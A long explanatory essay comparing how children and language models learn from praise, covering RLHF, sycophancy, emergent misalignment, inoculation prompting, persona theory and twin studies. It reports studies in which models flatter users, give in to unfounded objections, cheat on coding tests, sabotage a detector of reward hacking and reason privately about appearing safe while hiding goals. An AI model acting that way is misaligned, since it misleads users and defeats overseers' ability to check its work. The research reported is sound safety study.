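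Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER (2009) avoids the cycles by treating feedback as a complete judgement on the action. It learns to predict how the trainer will rate each possible action in the current situation, then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. A TAMER dog at the edge of the path compares −1 for stepping off with whatever praise it expects for continuing, and it continues. Because it ignores later ratings, the treat for coming back doesn't affect its choice. But TAMER can't plan, so it relies on the trainer to judge each step by where it leads. If the trainer praises every step on the path, in either direction, the dog could still wander.

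COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), starts from the observation that trainers judge an action against what the learner usually does. In reinforcement learning, this comparison is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does there. Suppose a step along the path is worth 10 and a step into the garden is worth 4. If the dog chooses each half of the time, V is 7 and the advantage of the path, Q − V, is 3. Once the dog chooses the path nine times in ten, V is 9.4 and the advantage is 0.6. When it always chooses the path, the advantage is zero. A trainer who gives feedback this way will praise the dog less as it improves.

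COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the advantage. In the version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes, f is 1, 0 or −1, and the core of the update is

θ ← θ + α × f × (slope of ln π(a|s) with respect to θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and π(a|s) is the probability of the action it took. Praise makes that action more likely in that situation, and criticism makes it less likely. Silence makes f zero and changes nothing, so the behaviour survives when the trainer loses interest. In this basic form the treat for returning to the path makes returning more likely, but doesn't make leaving more likely, so the cycle disappears too. The algorithm also has to allow for the trainer's reaction time, which was about 0.2 seconds in the original work and just over a second in the 2019 study.

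According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), COACH performed well when a person used it to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to navigate and follow. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a theoretical paper, proves that a close relative of COACH settles on a stable behaviour if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. Real trainers only approximate this. In the virtual dog experiment, praise declined as the dog improved, but it had not reached zero after a week of perfect behaviour, as it would have if it equalled the advantage. The extra praise does little harm to COACH, because it only makes a correct action slightly more certain.

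TAMER and COACH both treat feedback as a comment on an action, but neither infers what the teacher is trying to achieve. The Bayesian learners in the dog experiment did infer the teacher's goal, so their inferences extended to actions they had never tried.

### The preference model

Chatbot developers call the network that predicts raters' choices a preference model. To train it, they show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The preference model gives each answer a score r, and its training fits the scores to this formula:

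P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. If the formula gave A only a 30% chance and raters choose A, a gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's.

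The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual goal as the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its score, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A weaker penalty makes β larger, so β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

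These two stages correspond to the two readings of praise. The preference model treats ratings as evidence of raters' hidden preferences, which is close to reading a message. The language model is then trained to maximise the resulting score as a reward. It can't collect extra reward by repeating steps, because in the simplest setup each answer gets one score at the end. But it can exploit any difference between what raters chose and what they would have chosen after checking the facts.

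The trained behaviour also lasts after the ratings stop, as it would in a learner that had understood a message. But here it lasts because developers freeze the weights, so no further learning can make it fade.

### Models that learn to please raters

Training can turn a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can only agree or correct the user. Before this training, it agrees 20% of the time. If the preference model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the β-th power of the raters' odds of choosing the agreeing answer.

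| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Model agrees when β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

Raters who slightly prefer flattery can therefore produce a model that flatters most of the time, and raters who slightly disfavor it can nearly eliminate it. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result and note that the effect almost vanishes if the original model hardly ever agrees with false beliefs, because training then has little to amplify.

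Raters seem to favour agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises that work and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that preference models often scored agreement higher, and that this shifted the language model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy, the habit of affirming a user's view even when it is wrong, from rising above its original level.

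Raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Later studies have had conflicting findings on whether sycophancy begins in pretraining or post-training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that part of the confusion comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence exceeds that answer's initial lead. If the lead is 1 on a log-odds scale and the user's claim removes 1.5, the answer changes. If post-training raises the lead to 3 and the claim now removes 2, the answer stays the same, even though the claim has more influence than before. The researchers therefore measured lead and influence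 separately in 13 model versions from five families, including versions saved before, during and after post-training.

The researchers found two habits with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim in the question. Every purely pretrained model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a source with a poor record. The second is giving in when a user objects. After a model had answered, the researchers wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its pretrained original, however certain it had been. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they had been confident in about as readily as those they had been unsure of.

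This helps explain Gemma's strong reaction when an adviser disagreed with it, because it links a similar weakness to post-training in other models. Some of the post-trained versions that gave in more often had only been trained to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences. So ratings can't be the only cause, and models may learn to give in from the example conversations. The models had only about 7 or 8 billion weights and answered multiple-choice questions, so the relative effects of examples and ratings could be different in larger systems.

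### Inferring what the raters meant

One could reply that a language model is much better placed than a virtual dog to understand what people mean, because its pretraining text contains many examples of teachers, pupils, critics and flatterers. Yao and colleagues also found that pretrained models give more weight to some speakers than to others. A model trained on thousands of ratings might come to represent that the raters want accurate and helpful answers, and then act on that even where the raters made mistakes.

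Training may well have this effect in part, since accuracy and helpfulness explain most ratings. Problems arise when raters make mistakes. Suppose that in 90 of 100 comparisons the accurate answer is also the more pleasing one, and the raters choose it. In the other 10 they must choose between accuracy and flattery, and they choose flattery 7 times. A model that does what the raters meant matches their choices 93 times, and one that does what pleases them matches 97 times. The training signal favours the second model, even if the first has understood the raters perfectly. A strong initial tendency towards accuracy could outweigh such a small advantage, but is less likely to with longer training or a larger β.

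A child can see who is praising her and for what, and can ask herself why. In standard preference training, the score isn't part of the text the model reads. It only determines how the weights change after the answer is finished, so the model can't identify a careless rater and discount the rating. Developers could include ratings and the raters' reasons in the text so that the model could interpret them.

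A chatbot comes closest to reading praise as a message when a user comments on its answers during a conversation. If someone writes "good, but too long", the model can infer what the person wants and shorten the next answer without any change to its weights. But chatbots tend to give in when a user objects without giving a reason, which shows that training on earlier feedback can distort how they read the next comment.

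## When a narrow lesson changes wider behaviour

Lessons can spread further than the teacher intended, in both children and language models. A teacher who praises a girl's drawing may mean that the picture is good, that drawing is a good way to spend the morning, or that the girl is an artist. If the girl treats the praise as a message, how much of her later behaviour it changes depends on which of these she takes it to mean.

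### A promised award for drawing

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published an experiment with nursery school children. They watched which children liked to draw with felt-tip pens during free play. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, they kept only the half or so who showed the most interest. Each child then drew for a few minutes in a separate room. The researchers promised some children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing.

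One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned awards. The researchers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing.

| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised an award | 8.6% |
| Surprised with an award | 18.1% |
| No award | 16.7% |

The promise of a reward seems to have halved the time children chose to spend on an activity they had enjoyed. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, because the reward gave the children a second reason to do something they already wanted to do. The study included only 51 children, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

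The delta rule can't produce this result on its own. Suppose drawing is worth 1 to a child for its own sake, and the certificate raises her estimate to 1.2. Once the certificates stop, the estimate falls back towards 1 but never below it, so she should draw at least as much as before. The surprised children received the same certificate and kept drawing, so the promise must have made the difference.

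Lepper and his colleagues explained the result with self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem had proposed a few years earlier. According to this theory, people learn what they like partly by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. A child who draws for no reward can conclude that she likes drawing, but a child who has been promised a certificate can also explain her drawing by the certificate.

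In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on rewards and interest. Some measured what people did when free to choose, and others measured how interesting people said the task was.

| Kind of reward | Effect on later free choice | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
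| Reward for doing well | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| Unexpected reward | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The figures are in standard deviations. An effect of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people later chose the task more than the average rewarded person did. Prizes and money tended to do more harm to children than to students, and praise helped children less.

*How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* summarises the meta-analysis and notes that the results for reported interest were substantially weaker. This is a problem for the theory, because people who have decided they don't like a task should say so. Some people may have stopped simply because the job felt finished.

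The effect may also be limited to certain tasks. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all the experiments used simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, and that the participants were mostly children. The classic studies also chose tasks or participants for which interest was already high. Someone who finds a task dull has little interest to lose, and Judy Cameron and colleagues reported in 2001 that rewards increased later interest in dull tasks. This fits the case of the children who kept eating a vegetable they disliked after the stickers stopped.

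The timing of a reward might matter as well. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* describes experiments in which a bonus paid immediately after a task increased people's interest in it, compared with a delayed bonus or none. *The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance* describes a long dispute over rewards for good performance, which some theorists think strengthen motivation and others think feel controlling and weaken it. The original result is fairly solid when people are promised a prize for a task they already enjoy, but it doesn't show that rewards generally destroy motivation.

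The lesson also didn't spread far. It carried over from the experimenter's room to the classroom, and from one week to another, but the activity was the same. Lepper and his colleagues didn't show that the children lost interest in painting or building blocks, let alone that they became less kind.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Language models can generalise much more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example the assistant wrote code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and did not mention the flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code.

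Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples. Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves against the aims and values its developers intended, and they call it emergent misalignment when a narrow lesson leads to such behaviour more widely. A version of the original paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

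Betley and colleagues ran two control experiments, and broad misalignment appeared in neither. In one, they trained models on secure code. In the other, they trained models to write the same insecure code for users who had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Damage from fine-tuning probably does not explain the misalignment, because it should have affected the models in the second experiment too. The researchers suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code.

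The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or cut-offs, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

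Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described a violent revenge. Another AI system scored each completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted the insecure model's average score from the secure model's.

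They found the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The two consistent models were very large, with 235 and 671 billion weights, and the gap in the largest was 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other. A model probably doesn't have to be that large to show the effect, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names a model with 32 billion weights as one of the two where the original team saw the strongest effects.

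The misalignment also developed late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained and found the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the coding task, so developers could avoid much of the problem by stopping early. However, a significance test can miss a small difference. Given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of the 235-billion-weight model responded much like the fully trained one.

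### Reward hacking at Anthropic

A developer is unlikely to train a product on thousands of examples of sabotage. A more realistic risk is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts any list might write one that always returns the one list the test checks for.

In an experiment reported in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and its scores on every test of misalignment got worse at about the same time.

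The model showed two harmful behaviours that it had not been trained to show. When researchers asked it to help with the code for a research project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the detector it produced was only 65% as effective as one from a normal model. When they asked it about its goals, half of its answers included private reasoning about appearing safe while hiding other aims.

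This is stronger evidence of a practical risk than the insecure code result, because the tasks came from real training and the model discovered by trial and error that cheating was rewarded. But the researchers made the cheating easy to find by supplying the documents. Further training on human preferences then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it stayed misaligned in some tasks where it acted on its own, such as coding.

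### Asking for the bad behaviour

The harmless version of the insecure code dataset suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. If a request for bad code keeps the lesson from changing a model's wider behaviour, developers can add such a request to their training examples and leave it out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they tested the resulting model without that instruction, it answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model wrote lower-case Spanish.

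The same method reduced misalignment. The team trained a model with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code. When they tested it without that line, it gave far fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on the code alone. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from about 20% to about 3%. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without being told to, but this training mostly didn't affect their wider behaviour.

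Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the examples less surprising. As in pretraining, the push towards a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is weaker when the model already expected it. For example, a model might give the bad answer 5% of the time without the instruction and 80% of the time with it. If we treat the whole answer as a single token, the instruction reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.2, so there is much less pressure to change the model's general character.

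Two results support this. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention flawed code gave no protection. In another experiment, the team taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented associations worked as an inoculation only after this training.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one model, no instruction produced cheating before training, but several still gave protection. That model had not learned to follow instructions, so the instructions may have changed its output probabilities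 without visibly changing its answers.

The method is also sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in the same study, 2 of 6 models also became more willing to misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to.

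MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation in the reward-hacking experiment by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests was 75 to 90% lower. The cheating itself is probably not the whole cause of the misalignment, because the same amount of cheating led to much less misalignment under a different instruction.

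The promised certificate may have worked in a similar way. In both cases something outside the learner explains the behaviour, so the behaviour is weaker evidence of what the learner is like. The certificate weakened the conclusion "I like drawing", and the instruction weakens the conclusion that the assistant is malicious. The parallel is incomplete because the children lost an interest they already had, whereas inoculation mainly stops a model from acquiring a new trait.

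### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that some of these remedies hide misalignment without removing it. They asked the usual questions, first unchanged and then with a feature of the training examples added. They asked the model trained on insecure code to put its answer inside Python code. For the model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip.

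| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

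The last row changes how to interpret the original control experiment. At least in GPT-4.1, the lesson still spread when the training examples included a request for teaching material, but only to questions that resembled those examples, such as a question about gender roles from someone preparing a class. In GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers was only 0.3% even with the cue. The third row is more encouraging, because ordinary training afterwards removed nearly all of the effect.

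Inoculation can also leave behind a cue that triggers the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. With a particular answer format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this. But when the researchers gave the trained model that instruction again, it claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often had the same effect.

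Inoculation can leave less misaligned behaviour behind when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless instructions with similar wording triggered misaligned answers only after training on the other model's answers. Not every model showed this advantage. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which may partly explain why inoculation worked well at Anthropic.

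### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, offers a general explanation. To predict text, a pretrained model has to simulate the people and fictional characters, or "personas", who might have written or spoken it. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers the user. Each answer used in training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training on it makes the personas who would have given that answer more influential.

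Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters for the Assistant, and is then trained on an example in which the Assistant writes flawed code that nobody requested.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of writing the flawed code | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 97% | 1% | 45% | 2% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 30% | 28% | 33% |
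| Saboteur | 1% | 60% | 28% | 65% |

A lesson about code can change answers on other subjects because the saboteur also has opinions about people and power. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might have supplied it, so the weights would stay the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Children praised for bullying learn to be bullies, while children praised for playing a bully in a school play learn to be good actors.

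Narrow training can also change wider behaviour when the training data is harmless. Models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s. Text that uses those names is likely to come from the nineteenth century. In another experiment, a model was trained on many descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

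Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger in misaligned versions. Misaligned behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it, so the pattern was at least part of the cause. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training had drawn on something the model learned before post-training.

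Personas also seem to spread in predictable ways. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a persona appears in the domain it was trained in often predicts its rate in other domains. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would later receive misaligned answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and Wu (2026) propose that a lesson spreads widely if it changes a default persona shared by all contexts, and stays local if it changes a persona used in only one context. This would help explain misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

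The Bayesian calculation has some problems if taken literally. After thousands of independent examples, the saboteur's weight in the table would be almost 100%, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions chosen in advance. A saboteur might hide its intentions most of the time, but that explanation would fit almost any rate. It is also unclear why misalignment should appear after the model has nearly finished learning the task, since the early examples are evidence about character too. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat all fine-tuning as Bayesian updating.

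The effects of harmless lessons can also be hard to explain with the theory. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Perhaps the text that models train on links odd tastes with hostile characters, but this is easier to say afterwards than to predict. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly criticises the original idea of a "malicious persona" as vague. It instead examines how similar the training data and the test questions already seem to the model before training.

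A persona does not account for everything an AI system does. Models make mistakes that no human character would, such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and some meaningless strings of characters make them comply with requests they usually refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a chemist who gets chemistry wrong. This is plausible, but if every unhuman response counts as a bad portrayal, evidence against the theory is hard to find.

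They are also unsure whether all goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. In one of their examples, developers train a system to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The system could learn to portray a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, neither character would be lying, so a developer who studied only the characters' intentions would miss that the system as a whole was deceiving the user.

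### Whether people generalise as widely

The school play comparison is an illustration, and Marks and colleagues cite no experiment on children to support it. In a fair human equivalent of the insecure-code study, researchers would pay people to plant flaws in software for weeks, then ask them about politics, medicine and their wishes for humanity. Nobody seems to have run such a study, so the evidence on people is indirect.

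A lesson sometimes spreads because it changes how people see themselves. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, 76% of those they had asked agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. Nearly half agreed when the first request had been about a different subject, keeping California beautiful. One explanation is that people who agree to a small favour start to see themselves as public-spirited. Later studies usually found much smaller effects, and some found none.

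Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested a similar idea with children in 1980. After children had given away some of their winnings from a game, an adult either praised the act or said that they must be the kind of person who likes to help. Among eight-year-olds, the remark about character led to more generosity later in other situations. This is close to what the persona selection model would predict, since the adult told the child what sort of character would act that way. But nobody showed that the remark changed traits other than generosity, such as honesty or courage.

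A lesson about one act can change a person's whole moral character only if that character is fairly unified. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested how unified character is in about 11,000 schoolchildren. They gave the children chances to cheat on tests and at games, steal coins and lie when they thought nobody would know. Their 1928 book reported that results from the different situations correlated only weakly, at about 0.23 on average, so a child who copied answers in class might well not steal coins.

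A weak correlation between single acts can still hide a general tendency, because any one act depends on a lot of chance. If single tests correlate at 0.23, the standard formula for combining them gives the correlation between two sets of nine tests as

(9 × 0.23) ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73

Children differ in overall honesty, but one instance of cheating is a poor predictor of what the same child will do elsewhere. This finding is about how behaviour varies between situations. It doesn't directly measure what happens after a lesson, but it makes a sudden change across all situations seem less likely.

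According to labelling theory in criminology, a teenager whom the courts treat as a criminal may come to see himself as one and act like one. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials involving 7,304 young offenders. Some went through the official justice system, while others were released or sent to a programme outside it. Official processing did not reduce later offending and seemed to increase it slightly, roughly equivalent to a rise in the reoffending rate from 50% to 55%. The results varied between trials.

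Elizabeth Cauffman and colleagues followed 1,216 boys for five years after their first arrest and reported in 2021 that the boys who were formally processed were more violent and more likely to be arrested again than the rest. The boys were not assigned at random, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Formally processed boys also spent more time with delinquent friends, were less likely to be in school and saw fewer opportunities ahead. Any of these could lead to more crime without a change in self-image, and the police may watch known offenders more closely. The trials support a modest effect of official processing, but they can't show that the label caused it.

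On this evidence, people generalise less widely from one narrow lesson than the most affected models do. What people learn usually spreads to similar acts or to the same act in a new place, and the effects are often small. The difference could partly reflect the conditions of learning. Betley's model received only examples of the same misbehaviour, 6,000 of them, while a boy with a criminal record also has parents, teachers and friends who treat him as something else. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, the models behaved well in most settings and badly in a few that resembled the bad examples. This pattern is closer to that of the schoolchildren who cheated on one test and were honest on the next, although an incidental detail, such as a mention of fishing in a question, is unlikely to make a child dishonest.

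## What upbringing changes in children, and what early training text changes in models

Children and models always have a longer history before they learn a narrow lesson. A schoolchild who cheats on a test has had years of family life, and a language model that trains on insecure code has already trained on trillions of words. To find out how that history affects them, researchers have to compare learners with different histories. For children, they mostly compare relatives, though in one trial they randomly chose which abandoned toddlers went to foster families. For models, they can repeat the training with different text.

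### Comparing twins

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers use this to divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability (h²) is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment (c²) is the share due to whatever makes children of one family alike, such as their parents' income. Everything else goes into a remainder. The correlations between twins should then be

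identical twins: h² + c²

fraternal twins: ½h² + c²

Suppose the correlation for some trait is 0.6 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins. Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one gives ½h² = 0.25, so heritability (h²) is 0.5. The shared environment accounts for 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 of the variance, and the remainder is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The remainder covers anything that makes identical twins differ, including separate friends, illnesses, chance events in the womb and measurement errors.

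The method assumes that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If such treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the corrected figures would be 0.4 for heritability and 0.15 for the shared environment.

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, which was nearly every twin study from 1958 to 2012. Applying the formulas to some of their average correlations gives these results:

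| Traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Higher-level cognitive functions | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

(A true share can't be negative, so the figure for personality means roughly zero.)

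The studies themselves reported an average heritability of only 0.49 and an average shared-environment estimate of 0.17. Polderman and colleagues say the difference arises because researchers usually drop the shared environment from the model when its estimate is negative, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. If chance pushes one estimate up to 0.1 and another down to −0.1, the average should be zero, but researchers will report 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05.

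Studies of other relatives can give lower heritability figures than twin studies. *Heritability of personality*, another meta-analysis, gives 0.47 from twin studies but 0.22 from studies of families and adopted children. Some genes may matter only in combinations, which identical twins share fully but other relatives mostly don't. Identical twins may also get more similar treatment than fraternal twins. Either effect would make the twin formulas overstate how much parents pass on to their children through genes.

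### What heritability leaves out

Heritability describes the differences among the people in a study, given the environments they grew up in. If every school in a country became equally good, schools would stop contributing to differences in reading, and the heritability of reading would rise, even though children would still learn to read at school.

Language is the clearest case. If a study recorded the first language of twins from all over the world, nearly every pair would match, whether identical or fraternal. Both correlations would be close to 1, so the estimates would be about 0 for heritability and about 1 for the shared environment. In a town where everyone speaks Hungarian, the same study would find no differences to explain. The samples in actual twin research have been closer to the single town than to the whole world. In the data of Polderman and colleagues, Asia accounted for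 about 5% of the twin samples, South America for 0.5% and Africa for 0.2%.

Children acquire religious affiliation much as they acquire language. *Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (1990), an analysis of 3,810 Australian twin pairs, found that affiliation passes down mainly through culture and that mothers have more influence than fathers. A moderate genetic effect appeared only in women who lived apart from their twin.

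How religious a person is follows a different pattern. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study of adult male twins in which genes accounted for 12% of the differences in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while the shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. The adolescent figures rest on what men of about 33 remembered, so they are less reliable. The shift still makes sense, because a child goes to church when his parents take him and an adult can stay at home. (Critics of shard theory, a proposal about how simple rewards build up human values, have used the heritability of values against it.)

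A share of 0.1 is also a larger effect than it sounds, because it is a share of variance, which is measured in squared units. The effect in standard deviations is the square root of the share. If the shared environment accounts for 0.1 of the variance in IQ, a home one standard deviation better than average raises IQ by √0.1 = 0.32 standard deviations, or nearly 5 points.

Adoption studies suggest that upbringing can raise IQ by a few points. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues compared 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which one boy had grown up with his biological parents and another with adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At 18 to 20, the adopted brothers' IQs were 4.4 points higher. Yet the IQs of unrelated children raised in the same adoptive home barely correlate by adulthood. Both findings can be true because agencies screen adoptive parents, so moving to an adoptive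 home may help a child even though the differences between such homes matter little.

### The Bucharest foster-care trial

Twin and adoption studies rarely include homes as bad as a poor institution. In 2001 researchers began a trial in Bucharest, where thousands of abandoned children lived in institutions and foster care was extremely scarce. They recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months and assigned half to foster families by drawing slips of paper from a hat. The other half received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The team built its own network of 56 foster families. Social workers supported these families and encouraged them to commit to the child.

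*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 measurements from follow-ups at ages 30 months to 18 years.

| Outcome | Foster-care group compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 |
| Physical size | +0.28 |
| Alpha waves in the brain | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Reactive attachment disorder (rarely seeking comfort from a caregiver) | −0.61 |
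| Disinhibited social engagement (being too familiar with strangers) | −0.35 |
| Internalising problems, such as anxiety | −0.22 |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | −0.05 (not significant) |

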